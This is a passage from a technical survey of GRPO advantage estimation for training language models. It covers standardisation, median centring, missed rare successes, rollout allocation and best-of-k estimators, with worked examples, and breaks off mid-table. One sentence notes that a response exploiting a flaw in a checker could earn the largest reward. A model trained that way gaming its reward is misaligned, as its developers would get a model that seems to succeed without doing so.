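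The ceiling therefore matters mainly when a training step combines several prompts. Suppose that seven responses to each of two prompts earn 0, and the remaining response earns 1 on one prompt and 100 on the other. Mean-centred GRPO gives these two responses advantages of 0.875 and 87.5. Standardised GRPO gives both 2.65, so the response that earned 100 has no more influence on the shared parameters than the one that earned 1. The squared advantages in each group always sum to G, so a prompt whose responses earn slightly different rewards has the same total squared advantage as a prompt with one exceptionally high reward.

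*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that trivial differences in reward can do serious damage. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. An agent earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a very small reward when its prediction of the next observation was more accurate than its previous one. When every attempt in a group failed, the rewards differed only by the prediction reward and a penalty for invalid actions, and standardisation scaled these small differences up to the usual size of advantages. In three runs that multiplied the prediction reward by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, with no trend, and the success rate always ended at 1% or less. (These advantages exceed the ceiling for a group of four because the program standardised up to 200 steps together, which allows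 values up to 14.) Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to the level of training without the prediction reward.

When groups are small, the divisor varies between groups sampled for the same prompt, so relative weights are preserved within each group but not necessarily across the prompt. Groups with an outlier have larger divisors than groups without one, which lowers the average influence of rare high rewards.

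Suppose a prompt allows a safe approach that always earns 1, and a risky approach that earns 10 with probability 15% and 0 otherwise. The risky approach has the higher expected reward, 1.5. Consider groups with four attempts at each:

- With probability 52%, no risky attempt succeeds. The safe attempts get +1 each and the risky ones −1.
- With probability 37%, exactly one risky attempt succeeds. The four risky attempts then average +0.24, because the single reward of 10 has inflated the divisor.
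- In the remaining 11% of groups, two or more succeed and the risky attempts average between +0.49 and +1.

Averaged over all these outcomes, a risky attempt has an advantage of −0.38 under standardised GRPO, so the policy moves towards the worse approach. With mean-centring alone, the average is +0.25 and the policy moves towards the better one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. This is the extreme case of the effect that made forecasts overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. The effect weakens as groups grow, because σ then varies little between groups.

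### Whether GRPO neglects high rewards

Unless all rewards are equal, GRPO gives the best response in a group a positive advantage, and no other response gets a larger one, so GRPO does not neglect it. With pass/fail rewards, a lone success gets the largest standardised advantage possible for the group's size, which Fatemi and colleagues put at 15.97 in a group of 256. In the example group, the response with a reward of 10 accounts for 87% of the sum of squared advantages and is the only one the update makes more likely.

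Some methods build on this concentration. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes reusing stored rollouts for training, with priority given to those with large absolute advantages. With pass/fail rewards, the largest belong to rare successes and rare failures. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Expand and Prune*, studied image generators and found that many rewards lie close to the group mean, where advantages are near zero. They sampled groups of 24 images and kept the 12 whose rewards had the greatest variance, which meant taking images from both extremes. Training on those 12 worked better than training on all 24. This supports the view that extreme rewards carry most of the useful signal, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the best images and how much from the worst.

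For pass/fail rewards, standardisation even gives rare successes somewhat more weight than expected reward does. With very large groups, training maximises 2 arcsin √p, so the weight is

φ′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

This is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 31.6 at a success rate of 0.1%. Small groups cannot deliver such a large weight. When p is tiny, a group of G contains one success with probability of about Gp and almost never contains two. The update from a group with one success is √(G − 1)/G times the difference between the success's log-probability gradient and the failures' average gradient. Averaged over all groups, the update is therefore about p√(G − 1) times the expected difference. The gradient of p is about p times the same expected difference, so the effective weight is

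φ′ ≈ √(G − 1).

The maximum size of a single advantage is therefore also the limit on the weight of a rare success. In groups of 8, that weight is 2.65 for very rare successes and 1.86 at a success rate of 50%. Mean-centred GRPO has a weight of 0.875 in both cases. The preference for rare successes is modest. It is also symmetrical, since a rare failure on an easy prompt gets a negative advantage of the same size.

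The criticism that GRPO neglects high-reward outliers is more accurate about the magnitude of the advantage than about its sign or rank, where it does not hold, at least for the best response. Expected reward includes no bonus for rarity, and the standardised advantage barely differs between a very high reward and a moderately high one. The criticism applies more strongly to the second-best response, since a single outlier can turn its advantage negative.

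### Reasons to keep the ceiling

A ceiling on the advantage is useful when rewards can be wrong or when their scales differ between prompts. If a faulty timer records a hundredfold speedup for an ordinary program, mean-centred GRPO gives that program an advantage of 87.4 in the example group. The group's root-mean-square advantage is 33, against 0.5 in an evenly split pass/fail group, so it has as much weight as 66 pass/fail groups. Standardisation keeps the program's advantage below 2.65. The ceiling does not correct advantages with the wrong sign, and a lucky or mistaken success still gets the largest advantage in its group.

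Standardisation also lets a developer mix tasks without putting their rewards on a common scale. A mathematics checker may return 0 or 1 while a reward model returns scores between −20 and 20. Without the divisor, the reward model's prompts could dominate training only because its scores span a wider range.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the divisor as an adaptive step size for each prompt, because the standardised gradient equals the ordinary gradient divided by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. Training therefore takes smaller steps on prompts whose rewards are widely spread and larger steps on prompts whose rewards are close together.

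Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of extreme rewards, but it can also magnify meaningless differences when a prompt's rewards vary little. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the standardised gradient that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. If the noise stays the same, halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

Even on a prompt with an extreme reward, the protection is incomplete. The outlier's own influence stays bounded, but Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as its reward grows without limit, all the other responses approach the same advantage, −1/√(G − 1). In the example group, the advantage gap between the response with reward 1 and each response with reward 0 is 1.44 when the highest reward is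 2, 0.31 when it is 10 and 0.03 when it is 100, at which point training hardly distinguishes between them.

Li, Tian and colleagues measured this effect on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses scored by a reward model. They changed one score per group and compared the advantages of the other 15 responses before and after. A shift of four standard deviations of the overall score distribution left 14.5% of the original contrast between those 15 advantages, and a shift of 16 left 3.6%. These are severe tests, because even the smaller shift was about 28 times the typical standard deviation within a group.

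Replacing the mean with a more robust centre did not help on its own. At the largest shift, 3.5% of the contrast remained, since the outlier still inflated the divisor. Li, Tian and colleagues therefore also compress large deviations before computing the divisor. If u is a reward's distance from the robust centre, they replace it with

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which is close to u for small distances and never exceeds κ in absolute value. With this change, 52% of the contrast survived the largest shift.

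The gains in training were small. The baseline was GSPO, a GRPO variant that keeps the standardised advantages but computes one probability ratio per response. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a learned reward model, the new advantages raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 percentage point over three runs. Two benchmarks improved clearly, two barely changed and one got slightly worse. The method also limits the influence of correct high rewards, so it is poorly suited to making a model learn more from genuine discoveries.

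### Centring on the median

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) addresses the reversed sign of the second-best response's advantage. Kim argues that in small groups a single high reward can raise the mean enough to make good responses look bad. To measure this, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, then drew subsets of 2, 4 and 8 and counted how often an advantage had the opposite sign from the one computed with the mean of all 128. These sign flips were most common in subsets of 2 and 4, and centring on the median reduced them. In a separate experiment with groups of 8, Kim reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training, and flipping 5% of them lowered final accuracy by about 4%.

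Sign flips are part of the variance in mean-centred GRPO's gradient estimate, and they do not make the expected gradient point in the wrong direction. A less noisy baseline can reduce these flips, but it introduces some bias.

MC-GRPO samples G + 1 responses, an odd number, and subtracts the median reward b. It then divides by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the distances |Rᵢ − b|:

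Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − b) / (MAD + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The response at the median has an advantage of zero, so the program leaves it out of the update and trains on the other G.

The table shows Kim's results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In the control, standard GRPO also sampled an extra response and dropped the one with the smallest absolute advantage.

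| Responses used per update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92% | 79.68% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 80.36% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 83.25% | 84.60% |

Across five combinations of model and dataset, MC-GRPO improved accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points with 2 responses per prompt, by 2.2 to 2.7 with 4, and by 0.02 to 2.6 with 8. Training took 6–26% longer. The extra response that MC-GRPO samples does not by itself explain the gains with 4 responses. The comparison with 2 responses is less certain, because Kim lists three sampled responses for MC-GRPO in one table and four in another. Kim also reports a single accuracy for each setting without error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

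Adding a ninth reward of 0 to the example group makes its size odd and leaves the median at 0. The responses with rewards of 10 and 1 then both get positive advantages. But more than half of the distances from the median are 0, so the MAD is also 0 and the formula divides by ε alone. If ε were 0.0001, the advantages would be 100,000 and 10,000. With pass/fail rewards, the MAD is 0 in every odd-sized group, because more than half of the rewards must be equal.

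Median-centring without a divisor avoids the problem. The advantages in the example group become 10, 1 and 0, which preserves the size of the high reward and no longer penalises the second-best response. Kim also tested this version by replacing the mean with the median in Dr. GRPO. With groups of 4, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in four of the five combinations and fell by 0.1 in the other. These experiments had no outliers like the 10, because the accuracy reward was 0, 1.5 or 2 on GSM8K and 0 or 2 on the harder mathematics problems. Kim notes that the results may not carry over to learned reward models, whose scores can be noisier.

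## What a small group fails to sample

GRPO can only reinforce responses that it has sampled. If the policy produces a certain kind of response with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no responses of that kind with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 1%, this is 92% in a group of 8, 85% in a group of 16 and 53% in a group of 64. A group would need 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. When a group includes none, reweighting the sampled rewards doesn't help, and neither does lifting the √(G − 1) cap on a single advantage. A curve fitted to the sampled rewards can estimate how good the unseen responses might be, but it doesn't supply a response to reinforce.

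A miss also changes which responses the update reinforces. In the example group, the response with a reward of 1 has a standardised advantage of −0.11 because another response earned 10. If that other response had earned 0, the advantage of the response with a reward of 1 would have been 2.65, and training would have moved the policy towards it.

### Updates that miss the rare correct response

With pass/fail rewards, a miss does no direct harm if all the rewards in the group are equal, since the group then causes no update. The damaging case is a group that contains both successes and failures but no rare success. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived its probability. Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt, and let q be the part of p that belongs to some rare set of correct responses, such as those using an unusual method. A group contains no rare correct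 response with probability (1 − q)^G. Two kinds of group in this total cause no update: those with only failures, which have probability (1 − p)^G, and those with only common successes, which have probability (p − q)^G. Subtracting them gives

P(update without a rare success) = (1 − q)^G − (1 − p)^G − (p − q)^G.

Suppose the success rate is 30% and a tenth of the successes are rare, so p = 0.30 and q = 0.03.

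| Group size G | All outcomes identical, no update | Update without a rare success | Update with a rare success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.0% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 72.6% | 21.6% |
| 32 | 0.0% | 37.7% | 62.3% |

The middle column peaks at an intermediate group size, exactly 8 in this example, because the chance of an update at first rises faster than the chance of drawing a rare success. Going from 2 rollouts to 8 makes an update more than twice as likely but still leaves a 78% chance of missing the rare responses. Beyond 8, nearly every group causes an update, and further rollouts mainly improve the chance of drawing a rare success. If the rare responses are a smaller share of the successes, the peak is higher and comes at a larger group size.

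The peak applies to a single group. For the same total number of rollouts, using groups of 2 leads to more updates with no rare success in the group than using groups of 8. Splitting 32 rollouts into sixteen groups of 2 would give about six such updates on average, compared with about three for four groups of 8 and 0.4 for one group of 32.

### How a missed response becomes rarer

A response that is not sampled in the group can lose probability even though it does not appear in the update. Suppose a prompt has one common correct answer with probability 27%, one rare correct answer with 3%, and ten wrong answers with 7% each. The policy has a separate score for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

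A group of eight contains the common correct answer twice and six different wrong answers, but misses the rare correct answer. Mean-centred GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. With a learning rate of 1, the common answer's score rises by 2 × 0.75/8 = 0.19, and each sampled wrong answer's score falls by 0.25/8 = 0.03. The rare answer's score doesn't change, but its probability falls from 3.00% to 2.88%, because probabilities must sum to 1 and the common answer gained more than the wrong answers lost. The policy's total success rate still rises from 30% to 34%. The probability that the next group of eight misses the rare answer rises from 78.4% to 79.2%, and each further miss of this kind makes another more likely.

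When a group does contain the rare answer, the update raises that answer's probability. If the two successes had been one common answer and one rare one, the rare answer would have risen to 3.24%. But with small steps, the rare answer in this example still loses probability on average at any group size. This is because the expected increase in a correct answer's score is proportional to the answer's probability, so it is nine times as large for the common answer as for the rare one. Larger groups reduce the random variation around this trend but don't reverse it, because the trend comes from the expected-reward objective itself. A real language model has no separate score for each answer, so reinforcing one solution may also help similar ones that the group missed.

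Plyusov and colleagues prove that, for a policy of this simple kind, the total probability of correct responses can rise while correct responses that were not sampled lose probability. They simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. Only the largest groups, of 131,072 rollouts, kept nearly all the probability of the individual correct responses. They do not treat such numbers as predictions for language models.

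### Scaling down prompts that succeed often

Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − c/G)^γ,

where c is the number of successes and γ is a constant, usually 0.5. With γ = 0.5 and a group of eight, the factor is 0.94 for one success, 0.71 for four and 0.35 for seven. The idea comes from focal loss, a method from image recognition that reduces the weight of examples a model already classifies well. Groups with many successes tend to draw the most probability towards the correct responses they happened to contain, so smaller updates from these groups slow the concentration. The factor is the same for the whole group, so a rare correct response gets no more weight than a common one beside it.

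The main tests trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The table gives average results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
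| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

GRPO's pass@256 is lowest at a group size of 8, which is consistent with the formula. At that size, F-GRPO raises pass@256 by 6.2 percentage points without extra rollouts and also improves pass@1. In all nine combinations of three models and three training methods (GRPO and its variants DAPO and CISPO), F-GRPO's factor raised pass@256 on mathematics by 0.3 to 8.1 points without lowering the average pass@1.

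But the gain at a group size of 8 only brings pass@256 back to about the level of the untrained model. Most of that gain also doesn't depend on which prompts the factor scales down. When Plyusov and colleagues instead lowered the learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller average updates, pass@256 reached 69.2%, a gain of 5.1 points compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO. The factor mattered more on three benchmarks outside mathematics, where pass@256 was 55.9% for GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 63.3% for F-GRPO.

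The evidence that missed responses cause the dip is also mixed. In its favour, correct solutions that were already unlikely under the base model became least likely after training with groups of 8. Across 1,263 such solutions, negative log-probability rose by 0.19 with groups of 2, 0.68 with groups of 8 and 0.52 with groups of 32, and F-GRPO reduced the rise for groups of 8 to 0.46. However, F-GRPO also raised pass@256 from 73.4% to 84.0% with groups of 8 in a maze task that accepted only one route per maze, where no rare alternative could be lost. Infrequent updates also only partly explain why groups of 2 preserve variety, since training with them still raised pass@1 from 10.9% to 36.2%.

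### Advantages in groups with mixed outcomes

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, among groups that cause an update, the mean-centred advantage is on average too low for prompts with a success rate below 50% and too high for prompts with a success rate above 50%.

If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, all eight fail in 0.9⁸ = 43% of groups, and practically no group succeeds eight times. The average success rate over all groups must be 0.10, so the 57% of groups with at least one success must average 0.10/0.57 = 0.176. In the groups that cause an update, the baseline is therefore 0.076 too high on average, which makes every advantage too low by the same amount. Averaged over individual rollouts, a success gets an advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.90, and a failure gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. On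 a prompt with a 90% success rate the errors are reversed, and a failure gets −0.79 instead of −0.90. If the success rate is below 1/G, every advantage in every mixed group is too low, because a mixed group contains at least one success and so has a mean of at least 1/G.

The theorem establishes less than the paper's title suggests. In the example, when failures in all-failure groups are included with their advantage of zero, the average advantage of a failure is −0.0875, or seven eighths of the correct −0.10. The remaining shrinkage by (G − 1)/G is the same for every prompt, so mean-centred GRPO does not neglect hard prompts relative to the expected-reward objective. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased when all groups are counted. The standardised form does underweight hard prompts in small groups compared with its large-group limit, as Bay and Yearick calculated.

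Their correction, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the policy's success rate across recent batches. It compares the group's success share ĉ = c/G with C and multiplies each advantage by

λ exp(± |ĉ − C|),

where λ is a constant. The sign is positive for successes on prompts that are harder than C and for failures on prompts that are easier. It is negative for the other responses. If C is 0.5 and one of eight rollouts succeeds, the success is multiplied by 1.45λ and each failure by 0.69λ. A lone success on a hard prompt therefore gets more weight than the expected reward would give it, which may be useful whether or not one calls it correcting a bias.

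Across three models and three GRPO variants, HA-DW raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. With GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised accuracy from 46.5% to 48.7%. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed value of 0.5 still gave 47.8%, so more than half of the gain required no history. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained model did 3.4% better on the hard ones, where the method gives successes more weight, and about the same on the rest.

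### Rare proofs that GRPO samples but does not reinforce

Drawing a rare success doesn't guarantee that training will make it more likely. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (June 2025), He, Fried and Welleck reported this problem in formal theorem proving, where a model writes proofs in the programming language Lean and software checks every step. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. Training clearly improved the chance of finding a proof in up to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

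To find out why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems, ranked the 32 attempts at each by their probability under the original model, and checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. GRPO had usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. They call this rank bias. Rank bias matters most to someone who samples many times, because a given relative increase in a success rate adds most to pass@k when that rate is about 1/k.

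The advantage formula doesn't explain the bias, since with pass/fail rewards every correct proof in a group gets the same advantage. He and colleagues suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, but did not identify a mechanism. Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward of the more probable correct proofs:

rᵢ = Rᵢ [1 − β (G − rankᵢ)/G].

Here Rᵢ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, β is 0.25, and the rank starts at 0 for the most probable attempt. A correct attempt receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable and almost 1 if it is the least probable, while a failed attempt receives 0. If only the most and least probable of eight attempts are correct, the less probable proof's advantage is 41% larger than the other's. The program skips groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, so that differences in rank alone never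 cause an update.

He and colleagues also found that making multiple passes over each batch helped. The first pass pushes the probable proofs up to GRPO's clipping limit, and later passes then act mainly on the rare ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version proved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
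| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one pass | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

Each extra pass took about 70 seconds per batch, compared with roughly 190 seconds for a full step with one pass. The last three versions also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. On its own, the stronger penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the original model. The unlikeliness reward improved results at large numbers of attempts but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The two-pass version made the model more likely to reinforce rare proofs than common ones.

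The reward has been less successful in ordinary mathematics. In Plyusov and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-7B with groups of 8, it raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.1% and left pass@1 almost unchanged, at 37.1%. The lower learning rate achieved about the same. The method needs a reliable checker because it gives the largest reward to the least probable response that passes, and a response that exploits a flaw in the checker may well be improbable.

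### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

The most direct way to miss fewer rare successes is to draw more rollouts for the prompts where they are rare. If a response has a 1% probability, going from 8 rollouts to 32 raises the chance of seeing it from 8% to 28%. If the total budget is fixed, the extra rollouts have to come from other prompts.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts. Its method, Rollout-GDRO, moves rollouts from solved prompts to harder ones while keeping the average at four per prompt. This raised pass@8 by a relative 9–11% over GRPO on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

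Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, found that a 3-billion-parameter model needed at least eight attempts to solve more than 28% of the problems in a mathematics dataset. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, starts with no assumption about a prompt's success rate and updates its estimate after every rollout. It then uses a table computed before training to choose which prompt gets the next rollout. With an average of 8 rollouts per prompt, AdaRoll improved final accuracy in all 42 comparisons with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, by 0.2 to 11.2 percentage points. On the MATH benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% with AdaRoll, compared with 42.6% with GRPO.

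This method needs no extra rollouts, but the table grows exponentially with the number of prompts that share a budget. Waiting for one result before choosing the next prompt should also make it harder to generate rollouts in parallel.

The gains don't come mainly from hard prompts. The version of AdaRoll with the best overall results allocates rollouts to raise the smallest reward variance in the batch. In the training steps that Moradi Kalarde and colleagues inspected, it used many extra rollouts to look for a failure on prompts where every response so far had been correct. Another version allocates rollouts to get at least one success on as many prompts as possible, which is much closer to searching for rare successes. It reached 47.0% on the same benchmark, better than uniform allocation but slightly worse than the variance-based version.

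Pilot-Commit goes further and postpones the hardest prompts. The method, from Kim, Yang and colleagues' *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), first draws a few pilot rollouts for three times as many prompts as the update needs. It then draws the remaining rollouts for prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%, because a group's gradient tends to be largest when its outcomes are evenly split. In one setting, 384 prompts received 16 pilot rollouts each, and 128 of them received 48 more. Each step used 12,288 rollouts instead of GRPO's 8,192 and took 1.21 times as long with a 14-billion-parameter model.

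With 64 or 128 rollouts per prompt, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy in fewer steps than GRPO and with 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts. With 16 per prompt, the reduction in rollouts ranged from none to a factor of 1.4, because the pilot stage used half of each selected prompt's rollouts.

These savings concern average accuracy, and the rule is a poor fit for someone who wants rare successes. One success in 16 pilot rollouts is a rate of 6.25%, which is below the rule's lower limit, so Pilot-Commit sets that prompt aside until a later epoch and leaves the success out of the update. When Kim and colleagues removed the lower limit, final accuracy was slightly worse, which they attribute to rollouts wasted on hopeless prompts.

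## Estimators that optimise the best of k within the group

Giving hard prompts more rollouts makes rare successes easier to find, but the update still optimises the average reward of a single response. Several research groups instead optimise best-of-k, the expected highest reward among k responses. If k is no larger than the group size G, each group contains enough responses to estimate the gradient of this objective without extra sampling.

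### The gradient and expected improvement

Let J_k be the average of max(R₁, …, R_k) over k independent responses to one prompt. The probability of the whole set is the product of the k individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The derivation of the ordinary policy gradient then gives

∇J_k = E[ max(R₁, …, R_k) Σᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ) ].

This form is correct but noisy, because every response in the set gets the same weight. A response with a reward of 0 gets as strong a push as the response with a reward of 10 in the same set. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this hitchhiking. The undeserved pushes cancel on average, but only over many sets. In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way got worse results as k rose from 2 to 8.

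A baseline removes most of the problem. For response i, let M₋ᵢ be the highest reward among the other k − 1 responses. It doesn't depend on yᵢ, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the difference is

max(R₁, …, R_k) − M₋ᵢ = max(Rᵢ − M₋ᵢ, 0).

If response i beats all the others, it has raised the best reward in the set by Rᵢ − M₋ᵢ. If it doesn't, the set would have done equally well without it. Since the k responses are interchangeable, the gradient becomes

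∇J_k = k E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ], where s(y) = E[ max(R(y) − M, 0) ]

and M is the best reward among k − 1 other responses. The quantity s(y) is the expected improvement: the average amount by which a response beats the best of k − 1 others, counting zero whenever it fails to.

The same gradient follows from the tail-probability curve. For rewards of zero or more, R − M is the total length of the thresholds that R exceeds and M doesn't. All k − 1 other responses miss a threshold τ with probability (1 − p(τ))^(k−1), so

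k s(y) = ∫₀^R(y) k (1 − p(τ))^(k−1) dτ.

Best-of-k corresponds to φ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the integrand is its derivative, φ′(p) = k(1 − p)^(k−1). With pass/fail rewards there is only one threshold, so a success gets a weight of φ′(p), where p is the success rate.

| Probability of exceeding the threshold | Weight for k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.00 | 7.94 | 113 |
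| 1% | 1 | 1.98 | 7.46 | 35.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.80 | 3.83 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.0000 |

Under best-of-k, the weight on a reward threshold approaches k as the policy exceeds it more rarely, so best-of-2 can at most double the weight that expected reward gives it. Best-of-8 gives a threshold more weight than expected reward does only if the policy exceeds it less than about 26% of the time. Best-of-8 favours rare successes much more strongly than standardised GRPO does.

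### Averaging over subsets of one group

A group of eight contains 28 different pairs and 70 different sets of four. Each set gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for its size, and so does their average, which is less noisy. The standard pass@k formula uses the same idea. For each response, the program averages the improvement over all possible sets of k − 1 others from the group. Calling this average sᵢ, the update is

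(k/G) Σ sᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ).

The program doesn't have to list the sets. It sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and asks how often each lower-ranked response j would be the best of the k − 1 competitors. That happens when the set contains j and k − 2 of the j − 1 responses ranked below it, so

sᵢ = Σ [C(j − 1, k − 2) / C(G − 1, k − 1)] (Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

where the sum runs over the responses j ranked below i.

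With k = 2, each response in the example group of six rewards of 0, one of 1 and one of 10 is compared with each of the other seven in turn. The 10 exceeds the six 0s by 10 each and the 1 by 9, so its score is (6 × 10 + 9)/7 = 9.86. The 1 exceeds the six 0s by 1 each and gains nothing against the 10, so its score is 6/7 = 0.86. The 0s never exceed another reward, so they score 0.

With k = 4, each response is compared with 35 different trios. The score of the 10 falls slightly, to 9.57, because a trio is more likely to include the 1, and the score of the 1 falls to 0.57 because a trio is more likely to include the 10.

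### From one set per group to many

In December 2024, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model for best-of-N sampling. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, describe the method as rewarding only the best response in each group. In one version they tested, the best response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. In the example group, the response with a reward of 10 gets an advantage of 8.625 and every other response gets 0. But subtracting the group mean credits the best response with its full lead over the average response, which is more than the amount by which it raises the group's maximum.

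*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zheng et al., 2025) scores each response by subtracting the group's result without that response from the result of the whole group. This works for any function of several responses, including majority voting. When the result is the highest reward and k equals the group size, the best response gets the gap between the best and second-best rewards, and the others get 0. In the example group, the response with reward 10 gets 9, and the response with reward 1 gets 0, the same as the failures.

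Such an update is sparse, because a group contributes nothing if two responses tie for the highest reward. With pass/fail rewards, only groups with exactly one success contribute. If the success rate is p, this happens with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1), which is highest at p = 1/k. In groups of eight, the probability is 39% when p is 12.5%, but only 3% when p is 50%.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average advantage from each response's advantage. In the example, this gives the response with reward 10 an advantage of 7.875 and each of the others −1.125. The update is denser but biased, because each response affects the average subtracted from its own advantage. They show that this variant maximises a weighted sum of the best reward, with weight (k − 1)/k, and the second best, with weight 1/k.

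*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) introduced the averaging over subsets in a method called PKPO, so k no longer has to equal the group size. A developer can sample 16 responses and optimise the best of 2, 4 or 8. PKPO also handles continuous rewards. Its computing time, most of which is spent sorting the group, is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the responses.

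Zhang and colleagues derive RSPO differently, by differentiating the probability that a given response is the best of k. Their formula for continuous rewards is algebraically identical to PKPO's, though written differently, and gives the same scores of 9.86, 0.86 and 0 in the example. RSPO's practical contribution is the recommendation to use a group size of at least 2k. With k fixed at 4, Zhang and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Groups of 4 did worst, since they contain only one set of four, and groups of 32 generally did best.

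Reusing a batch for several updates requires GRPO's probability ratios. For best-of-k, the exact correction multiplies the ratios of all k responses in each set, so the shortcut based on sorting no longer works. Bagirov and colleagues write each ratio as 1 + δ and keep only the terms that are linear in δ. The product becomes 1 plus the sum of the δs, and sorting works again. The approximation requires ratios close to 1, which is harder to achieve with long responses because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. In their experiments, responses had at most 256 tokens.

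### The leave-two-out baseline

The scores in PKPO and RSPO are never negative, so their average is above zero in any group that gives a signal. This positive average favours whatever the policy happened to sample, which adds noise. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaxPO, which removes the positive average with a second baseline.

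The leave-one-out baseline for a response is the average score of the other responses. It is unbiased for ordinary rewards but not for expected improvement, because the other responses are scored partly by comparison with that response.

With k = 2, the baseline for one of the 0s in the example group is the average of the other seven scores, 1.53. If this response had earned 10 instead, the score of the original 10 would have fallen to 8.43 and that of the 1 to 0.71, giving a baseline of 1.31. A response's baseline therefore depends on its own reward, which biases the gradient.

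MaxPO removes a response from the group before computing that response's baseline. It then scores each remaining response against sets of k − 1 competitors drawn from the rest of the reduced group. The name leave-two-out refers to the two responses excluded from every set of competitors, which are the one whose baseline is being computed and the one being scored.

Deleting one of the 0s from the example group leaves five 0s, a 1 and a 10. The 10 then scores (5 × 10 + 9)/6 = 9.83, the 1 scores 5/6 = 0.83, and the seven scores average 1.52. This average is the baseline for the deleted 0, and it doesn't depend on the deleted response's reward. The deleted 0 therefore has an advantage of 0 − 1.52 = −1.52. By the same calculation, the 10 has a baseline of 0.14 and an advantage of 9.71, and the 1 has a baseline of 1.43 and an advantage of −0.57. The advantages in any group sum to zero, including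 the eight here.

Takashiro and colleagues show that this advantage equals the average best reward of the sets of k responses that contain the response, minus the average best reward of the sets that don't. Pairs that contain the 1 have an average best reward of 2.29. Pairs without it average 2.86 because they are more likely to include the 10, so the advantage of the 1 is −0.57.

| Method | k | Advantage of the 10 | Advantage of the 1 | Advantage of each 0 |
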